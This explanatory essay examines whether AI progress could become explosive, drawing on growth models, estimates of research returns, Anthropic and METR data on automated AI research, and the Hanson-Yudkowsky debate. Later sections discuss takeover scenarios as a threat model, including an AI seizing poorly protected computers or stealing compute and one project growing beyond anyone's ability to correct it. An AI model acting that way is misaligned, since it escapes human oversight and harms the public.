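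By year 4, speed has doubled only five times instead of infinitely many times. After that, it increases sixteenfold every year, which is ordinary exponential growth with no singularity. At the original pace, a sixteenfold increase took eight years. The growth rate has risen eightfold in under four years, whereas on Kurzweil's fitted curve it takes a century to rise 3.4-fold.

Solomonoff's own model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was slower and more careful. It assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that people buy AI researchers at a steady rate. The community of computer scientists, human and artificial, grows with the amount spent and with what each dollar buys. The cost of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of that community. Combining these two relationships gives an equation containing the square of the community's size,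 and therefore a singularity.

Solomonoff calculated that growth would reach infinity after 4.6 years if people spent enough in the first year to match the human community. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

Solomonoff wrote that an infinite result usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and that his own equations depended on the cost of computing continuing to fall. He still thought a hundredfold increase in the scientific community within those 11 years was very likely. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, space travel, fusion bombs and computers all arriving in a single year.

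Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely to prevent a singularity. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades, and improving how a model is trained can take months. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but the gains would probably soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. He suggests that an intelligence explosion might begin at the exponential pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens each round of improvement, then settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off. It might level off far below the limits of intelligence, for example because training data or the underlying type of algorithm is inadequate.

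Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get a similar result from a model in which improvements arrive at random times. Any fixed delay before an improvement takes effect prevents a singularity, although growth can still be doubly exponential. Without a delay, a strong enough loop reaches infinity, but the date is uncertain even for someone who knows all the parameters. This uncertainty stays proportional to the time remaining, so an estimate that might be off by half when ten months remain might still be off by half when one month remains.

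### The doomsday equation

World population once seemed to be growing towards a finite-time singularity. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), they argued that humans, unlike other animals, communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population can solve more problems and grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering the previous 2,000 years.

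In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes the model as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with a best-fit k of about 1. Economists apply the same power law to AI, with the exponent p = 1 + k close to 2. At that exponent, each doubling of N should take about half as long as the one before.

The curve predicted population well for three decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) cites an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the curve consistently beat conventional forecasts, which underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Willms finds population slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Growth then fell behind. Newkey-Burden's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports that the formula predicted more than 25 billion people for 2020. In October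 2026 there were about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

Demographers had objected from the start that a population cannot double in less than nine months, Newkey-Burden writes. This minimum generation time prevents the population from becoming infinite. But the curve would not have required such fast doubling until about 18 months before doomsday, and it stopped matching the actual population decades earlier. By 2026 the birth rate had fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level. The equation assumed that greater wealth and knowledge would always lead people to have more children, and the feedback loop ended when they no longer did.

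Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that Heinz von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population, and that the doomsday he chose was his birthday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", like a thermostat for population. His 1960 paper urged people to halve the birth rate, which has since roughly halved, although Nautilus credits rising living standards.

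The episode partly supports both sides of the Singularity dispute. Growth was faster than exponential for a long time, and forecasters who assumed otherwise did worse. But a curve that had fitted 2,000 years of data and then passed a 30-year test was badly wrong within another 30 years. Birchenall points out that someone extending Neolithic trends from 200 BCE would have predicted today's population for the year 1000. A single smooth curve may be the wrong description, and Hanson reads the long record as a series of separate exponential eras.

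### Kurzweil's milestone charts

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration before computers comes from charts of milestones in the history of life and technology, including the first living things, brains capable of abstract thought and the first human technology. One axis shows how long ago each event took place, and the other shows how many years passed before the next. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line, so major changes appear to have come faster and faster for billions of years.

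Critics, including the science writer Adam Becker, object to the choice of milestones. People know more about recent history and divide it more finely. Someone who lists one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million and so on will get a straight line whatever happened in between, because each gap is nine-tenths of the distance to the present. A scholar in 1500 could have drawn the same line and concluded that history was accelerating towards 1500. Kurzweil also plotted other people's lists, but those people lived in roughly the same period and would tend to have the same bias.

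The charts also fit badly with Kurzweil's own equations. If the gaps between milestones always shrink in proportion to the time remaining before the present, infinitely many milestones must happen before the present. This implies a finite-time singularity at the date the chart was drawn, but Kurzweil denies that growth rates ever become infinite. His figures on the cost of computing are much better evidence because anyone can check what a machine cost and how fast it ran, though they cover only about a century and one technology.

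According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and later extended it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### What a growth curve can reveal about danger

Even with good data, nobody could tell early on which kind of growth is under way. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This is faster than exponential, but Ord shows that if the pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²) and never reaches infinity. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future course of the process, so nobody can confirm one or rule it out from a limited stretch of data without strong assumptions about the rest.

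It can take a while to notice that progress is speeding up. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress. Their approximate formula gives about 29, assuming their illustrative value for the strength of the feedback, improvements of 10% each and a 5% error rate. By then, capability has increased roughly fifteenfold. Real observers would usually need longer because they don't see every improvement when it happens.

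The apparent shape of growth also depends on how it is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear on the Elo rating scale but exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A measure can even go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI becomes perfectly reliable at some task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its success rate only rises to 100%. It might still be unable to do many other things that people can do.

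AI progress could be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord imagines AI making research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. The world would then get a decade of progress every year, and safety researchers, companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability. Larger jumps between models would also leave fewer chances to learn from the problems of moderately powerful ones. The risk depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast people can understand it and react. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

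Kurzweil's case against a mathematical singularity is strong, but the rupture view does not depend on such a singularity. Yudkowsky's version of the intelligence explosion ends at a physical limit, and a jump from one exponential to a much steeper one would be enough to break the old trend. Smooth growth would not show that Kurzweil was right to expect abundance, because none of these equations includes the AI's goals, and the same growth in capability could come from AI that shares human values or from AI that does not.

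## Whether automated AI research speeds itself up

An AI system that can do research adds to the workforce that builds its successor. A better successor adds even more, which speeds up research. But researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work, which slows research down. Economists compare the two effects with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. In the simplest model, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

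### The loop as an equation

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems take over research tasks, enlarging the effective workforce. That workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and methods behind AI, because a company can use better software almost immediately, while better chips usually depend on factories that take years to build.

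Earlier technologies had similar loops. Better chips ran better tools for designing chips, for example, but people still did much of the designing. AI could take over a growing share of research and eventually all of it. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues think the estimate of 20 million could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than current systems.

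To find out whether such a workforce would keep speeding up, they use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed workforce improves the software by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the faster that percentage falls.

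Once AI does all the research, the workforce depends on the software. Chan and colleagues assume that E is proportional to A, since software that runs twice as efficiently lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate then becomes:

(1/A) dA/dt = cA^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. The returns to research effort are the ratio r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labour. Below 1, each doubling of quality takes longer than the one before. At exactly 1, all doublings take the same time, and above 1 they get shorter. In terms of Ord's power law, the exponent p is 1 + λ − β, so it is above 1 exactly when r is.

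Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They start from 4.5 months, which is about how long software improvements have recently taken to double the efficiency of AI training. The table compares this case with two lower values of r, keeping β the same:

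| Doubling of software quality | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r ≈ 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Third | 6.0 months | 4.5 months | 2.6 months |
| Fourth | 6.8 months | 4.5 months | 2.0 months |
| Ninth | 13.8 months | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Total for nine doublings | 76 months | 40.5 months | 17 months |

In the last column, even an infinite number of doublings would take only about 19 months. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the equation breaks down in the limit. They count nine doublings because the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5. The nine doublings take about a year and a half, after which what used to be a year's progress takes about five weeks. With r at 0.8, nine doublings still make the software 512 times better, but they take more than six years, and progress keeps slowing.

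The example starts at today's pace, so it leaves out the jump from suddenly adding millions of researchers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, predicts that automation would speed up progress at first whatever the value of r. Progress would then keep accelerating or slow down again, depending on how strong the loop was. A sudden burst of progress would therefore not prove that r is above 1.

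### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated it from the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third excludes values below 1, at which the loop fades.

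Purely as an illustration, Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the first interval and found a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the median time until the equation reaches infinity was about 17 months, but there was a 15% chance that it would take more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. If r is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates, but too slowly to be called an explosion.

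The estimates could also be biased. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people who published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly in the same period, and some ideas only help at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, gives large gains only with a lot of computing power. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have come from greater computing power. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

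Correcting other omissions would raise r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways of using tools. They also count researchers without considering that one brilliant researcher might achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not. After trying to allow for several such factors, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that the software loop accelerates at about 50%. That seems fair, because the data make acceleration plausible but come from too few fields over too short a period to show that r is 1.4 rather than 0.9.

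### What could slow the loop

The exponents account for ideas getting harder to find, but the equation leaves out several other obstacles, including the computing power needed for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might help them do so more often, though nobody yet knows how large the experiments will have to be.

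Training data could also run short. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. AI companies have partly got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed, which works best when a computer can check the answer quickly. AI research is fairly well suited to this because an agent can change training code, run it and measure the result. Biology is less suited because its experiments are slower and more expensive.

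Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If people still have to do them, human speed will limit progress however fast the AI works. In economic models, such tasks need not prevent an explosion as long as automation keeps spreading quickly, but Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will matter.

The last obstacle is that a large training run can take three months or more, which limits how short the generation time can get. Using the same exponents as before, Li and colleagues calculated that if every improvement took three months to reach the AI workforce, the total number of doublings would itself double about every 6.4 months in the long run. This would still be an explosion in the ordinary sense. Companies can also improve a finished model several times without retraining it from scratch.

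Li and colleagues also considered what would happen if companies moved AI labour to other work, such as safety research. Moving a fixed share would only delay the explosion. For the explosion to become steady exponential growth, the share would have to keep rising, reaching 47% when capability was ten times today's level and 85% when it was a thousand times.

### Chips, factories and the rest of the economy

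Even if the software loop is too weak on its own, other loops could strengthen it. Forethought describes one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Its estimates are rough and assume that AI has fully automated the work in question:

| Loop | Main source of delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement before physical limits |
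|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Better chip designs | Months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| More chips | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The slowest loops are the most likely to accelerate. Historically, each doubling of research on computer hardware has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. In factories, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many new robots. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops together and about 90% for all three. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

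The order of the loops affects how sudden the change would be. AI companies will probably automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and they already have the data. If that loop is strong, most of the acceleration could happen before any new factory opens. If it is weak, progress might start at about the pace of the early 2020s and become extremely fast only years later, as automation spread to chip design and production. Forethought also finds a mixed case plausible, in which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, slows down, and then speeds up again as hardware improves. Kurzweil's unbroken curve is much closer to the slow case than the sudden one, although the slow case also ends with AI improving far faster than before.

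*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models an economy in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. Growth can feed on itself because technical advances help researchers in other sectors and because a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Kurzweil left out the second effect when he assumed that spending on computers grows at a rate that doesn't depend on the growth of the economy.

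In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks did not change the result, provided that automation spread fast enough. That condition is important because the speed of automation is one of the main things in dispute. The studies are also less independent than they look, because Tom Davidson of Forethought and the economist Anton Korinek helped write both the working paper and Chan and colleagues' article.

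### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

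A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argued that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Readers discussing an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa raised a related point. If an engineer spends half the day on other work that can't go faster, even instant coding can at most double the engineer's output.

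Other figures come closer to measuring research. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI found that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues point out that an agent's running time is not the same as useful research labour, and OpenAI noted that it had more computing power than before and that people still had to steer the work. Neither figure is enough to estimate r, which depends on what the extra labour achieves.

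Anthropic's tests show uneven progress. In one, the company asks its models to speed up a small training program, with the goal and the measure of success fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

In another experiment, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

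Choosing what to work on remains harder for AI. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Because the sample included only wrong turns, these results do not mean that the AI has better judgement overall.

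Another common measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a study by the AI evaluation group METR, defined it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic reports that its models could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The horizon was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. A model with a long horizon can carry out a large, well-defined piece of work, though it may still fail half of the tasks of that length. The time horizon doesn't measure how well a model chooses research questions or how much it speeds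 up the company using it.

### Has progress become faster?

Surveying employees is the easiest way to find out whether AI speeds up research, but it is unreliable. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) argued that a similar staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and because earlier research had found that people judge such effects poorly.

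When individual researchers work faster, overall progress speeds up by less, because experiments still need time and computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* roughly estimates that research labour would have to be about five times faster to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had implied a figure closer to 40 times.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, as Infobae's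 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

This is the best evidence so far that the first half of the loop works, but the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

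AI progress can also double in speed for reasons other than automated research, such as a new technique. The research group Epoch AI found that its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

The size of the bend also depends on where it is placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of Anthropic's estimates from spring 2026. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it changed with the next version. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no scale of AI capability guarantees that every extra point represents the same improvement, so a curve that bends upwards on one scale might be straight on another.

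Even if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, r could still be below 1, because more labour speeds up research whatever the value of r. People were still directing the research, mostly with AI as an assistant. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this conclusion. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the gains had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching it.

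### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this idea rests on growth assumptions that nobody has justified.

In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He finds little such evidence in the work of the philosopher David Chalmers, who assumed that a more intelligent designer can build proportionally more intelligent systems. Chalmers pointed to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average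 person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that many people as intelligent as Turing designed nothing comparable.

Estimates of r are better evidence because they come from data on several areas of AI research and allow for diminishing returns. But Thorstad's point still applies to long extrapolations. Chan and colleagues mostly argue that years of progress might happen in months. The data support this smaller claim much better than they support growth far beyond human intelligence.

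Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In chipmaking, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research effort. Thorstad is right about this, but r can stay well above 1 even when ideas get much harder to find. An eighteenfold increase in effort is just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of output, which is also Forethought's figure for computer hardware. That figure includes spending on equipment, so it would be lower for labour alone.

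His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If people still had to do a tenth of AI research at their old speed, progress could become at most ten times as fast, even if the rest of the work became instantaneous. Davidson and colleagues answer that an explosion remains possible if automation keeps reaching the remaining tasks quickly enough. They model the conditions for an explosion but don't establish that those conditions will be met. Even a tenfold acceleration would be a dramatic break with past trends.

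Thorstad adds that every growth process eventually meets physical limits. Transistors, for instance, are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Nobody in this debate denies that r must eventually fall below 1, so the question is how soon. Forethought estimates that the first AI to match top human experts might need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses while learning. Since the brain already learns with so much less, much more efficient training is physically possible. Forethought also allows for a further ten-millionfold improvement beyond the brain, which is much more speculative.

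Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972. Ord points out that scales such as chess ratings can make rapid progress look slow, but the objection still affects the equation for r.

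Chan and colleagues assumed that effective research labour grows in proportion to software quality. This is reasonable when better software lets a company run more copies of the same AI, but they admit it is questionable when the software makes each AI more capable instead. If labour grows only as A^s, with s below 1, the loop accelerates only if sλ is greater than β, which requires s to be above about 0.72 for their values. If labour grew in proportion to the logarithm of A, as linear gains from exponential resources would suggest, acceleration would eventually stop.

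### How early anyone could tell

In Li and colleagues' model, the date of an explosion and the chance of foreseeing it both depend heavily on whether progress comes in many small improvements or a few large ones. With the exponents from Chan and colleagues' example and improvements of 1% each, the explosion comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each improvement doubles capability, the average is 19 months, as in the simple calculation, but the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

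Their ideal observer sees each improvement as it arrives, knows the initial rate, and only has to choose between steady progress and one specific rate of acceleration, with a 5% risk of error:

| Size of each improvement | Number the observer must see | Average time until then | Average time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
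| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (a tenfold increase) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

These times illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. Someone who did not know the initial rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many observations, although Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough to detect it reliably.

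An AI company's researchers see many small improvements that reach the public as a few large ones, when the company releases a new model. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate rose to 1.9 because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

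## Whether one AI project can leave the rest of the world behind

A company that uses its newest AI for research before anyone else has access to it might pull away from its rivals. The size of that lead matters as much as the speed of progress. If one project overtook everyone else, its designers' choices would decide the outcome for the world, and nobody outside the project would be strong enough to correct a mistake. Markets, courts and governments would have a chance to respond if many companies and countries shared the gains, and no single design would be decisive.

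AI researchers distinguish between a takeoff spread across the economy and a local takeoff, in which one project gets from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI by itself. Either kind could be fast. Hanson pressed Yudkowsky for evidence in a 1998 exchange on the Extropians' list, and later came to expect extremely fast growth that no single project would control.

### The company that improves its own tools

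Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden leap in AI's abilities through self-improvement. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI written by programmers would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

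Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. A better version of the first leads to a better version of the second, and so on back to the first. The company plans to spend millions on this cycle, keep its main improvements secret, and then suddenly enter and dominate most industries once its costs are low enough. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

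Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would help his team make better tools. By 1968 the team could show an audience a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the most powerful invention of the century better than almost anyone, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

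Engelbart never planned to take over the world, as Hanson acknowledged, and one failure can't show that every such plan would fail. But given that failure, anyone who expects a runaway AI project has to explain what it would have that Engelbart's team lacked.

Hanson also wrote that a winner's lead tends to grow if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink if competitors buy parts from one another, follow common standards or find out about one another's work. He thought leads had shrunk over time. The form of life that exists today seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread much more evenly because information leaked.

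Yudkowsky accepted the list but added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

### A few jumps in growth

Hanson based his forecast on growth over very long periods, which he saw as steady except for rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The pattern suggested that another jump was due within about a century. It would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to every month. Hanson put the chance that this pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half.

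Hanson's forecast fits neither of the two main views of the Singularity. The growth rate would break with the past, as in the rupture view, but the whole economy would take part. He expected the jump in growth to come from emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains, and he thought companies would sell the emulations' labour.

Four events are a very small sample to extrapolate from. A jump that spreads widely can also be disastrous for those it leaves out. Hanson himself says that humans displaced chimpanzees and farmers displaced hunters.

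Yudkowsky repeated his objection to Kurzweil, that past growth curves are no guide once much faster minds do the inventing. But Hanson also expected progress to speed up, so the objection did not settle who would own the faster progress.

### Yudkowsky's case for a single winner

Yudkowsky thought AI differed from Engelbart's tools because an AI could improve its own mind. Evolution produced brains, and brains produced science and technology, but people had not yet used their discoveries to redesign the human brain. The computer mouse, for example, did not enlarge the prefrontal cortex of Engelbart's engineers. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking might become a better researcher with each successful change.

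He expected such a loop either to die out or to take off, because growth would stay gentle only if diminishing returns were exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely. He compared the loop to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions, and the reaction keeps growing only if k, the average number of fissions that each one causes, is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas it would have levelled off with a k of 0.9994.

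A project might also jump ahead by gaining a lot of computing power at once, for instance if its AI took over poorly protected computers on the internet. Or its researchers, human or artificial, might find a deep insight that makes a whole class of problems easier, as Newton's calculus did.

None of this shows that improvements would stay with one project. Yudkowsky argued that they would, because AIs would find it hard to trade them. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and neither can simply copy the other's thoughts. Copying is even harder if their designs differ. In 2008, programmers rarely bought ready-made knowledge for a new AI and usually found it easier to let the system learn from data. An AI could likewise change its own code much more easily than adapt the change for another AI.

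Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then settle on common standards, after which loners who begin from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements. He also thought AI depended much less on clever architecture than on "content", his word for a large stock of accumulated knowledge.

Hanson illustrated this with a project that finds twenty deep insights, each of which doubles its AI's effectiveness. Together they make the AI about a million times more effective, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world. An AI that started at the level of one person would need about 33 doublings to match ten billion people. Yudkowsky thought adding up minds this way was misleading, because four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and ten thousand researchers can't do in a year what a hundred can do in a century.

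Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, raised a more practical possibility, in which the first company to emulate human researchers cheaply could either sell the emulations' labour or have them work on better emulations. Hanson expected the company to find the revenue from selling irresistible, even at the risk of leaks. Shulman thought it would gain much more by keeping its technology secret for a while, because it would get far more research for its money than any rival.

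Hanson answered that a company using its own product gives up the income from selling it, so the research isn't really cheap. James Miller, another guest, added that a promising rival could borrow all the money it needed. But money would not immediately give the rival the secret design, so Shulman's argument depends mainly on how long the company can keep the design secret.

Hanson understood Yudkowsky to expect a local takeoff within a few weeks, but Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

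Yudkowsky also argued that people would be in trouble even if AIs did share their improvements. Hanson had explained that chimpanzees couldn't acquire the innovations in early human brains because genes rarely cross between species. Yudkowsky saw a similar barrier between AIs and people, who can't install a better algorithm in their heads. A shared takeoff might therefore still exclude humanity, although this argument doesn't refute Hanson's case against a single winner.

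### *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the problem as one of investment. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which in turn let it do more thinking. He used k as a metaphor for the return on this investment and described three scenarios:

- If k is below 1, the explosion fizzles. Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve only a little more than one would.
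- If k is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the world's thinking. No single AI contributes more than a tiny share of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- If k is well above 1, the first AI to get lasting returns improves very quickly by rewriting its software and buying or stealing computing power. It becomes vastly more capable before it needs any new chip factories.

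How fast a chain reaction grows depends on the length of each round as well as the return. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor came out late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them, so its intensity took two minutes to double. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. The length of each round, or generation time, is equally important in Ord's later equations.

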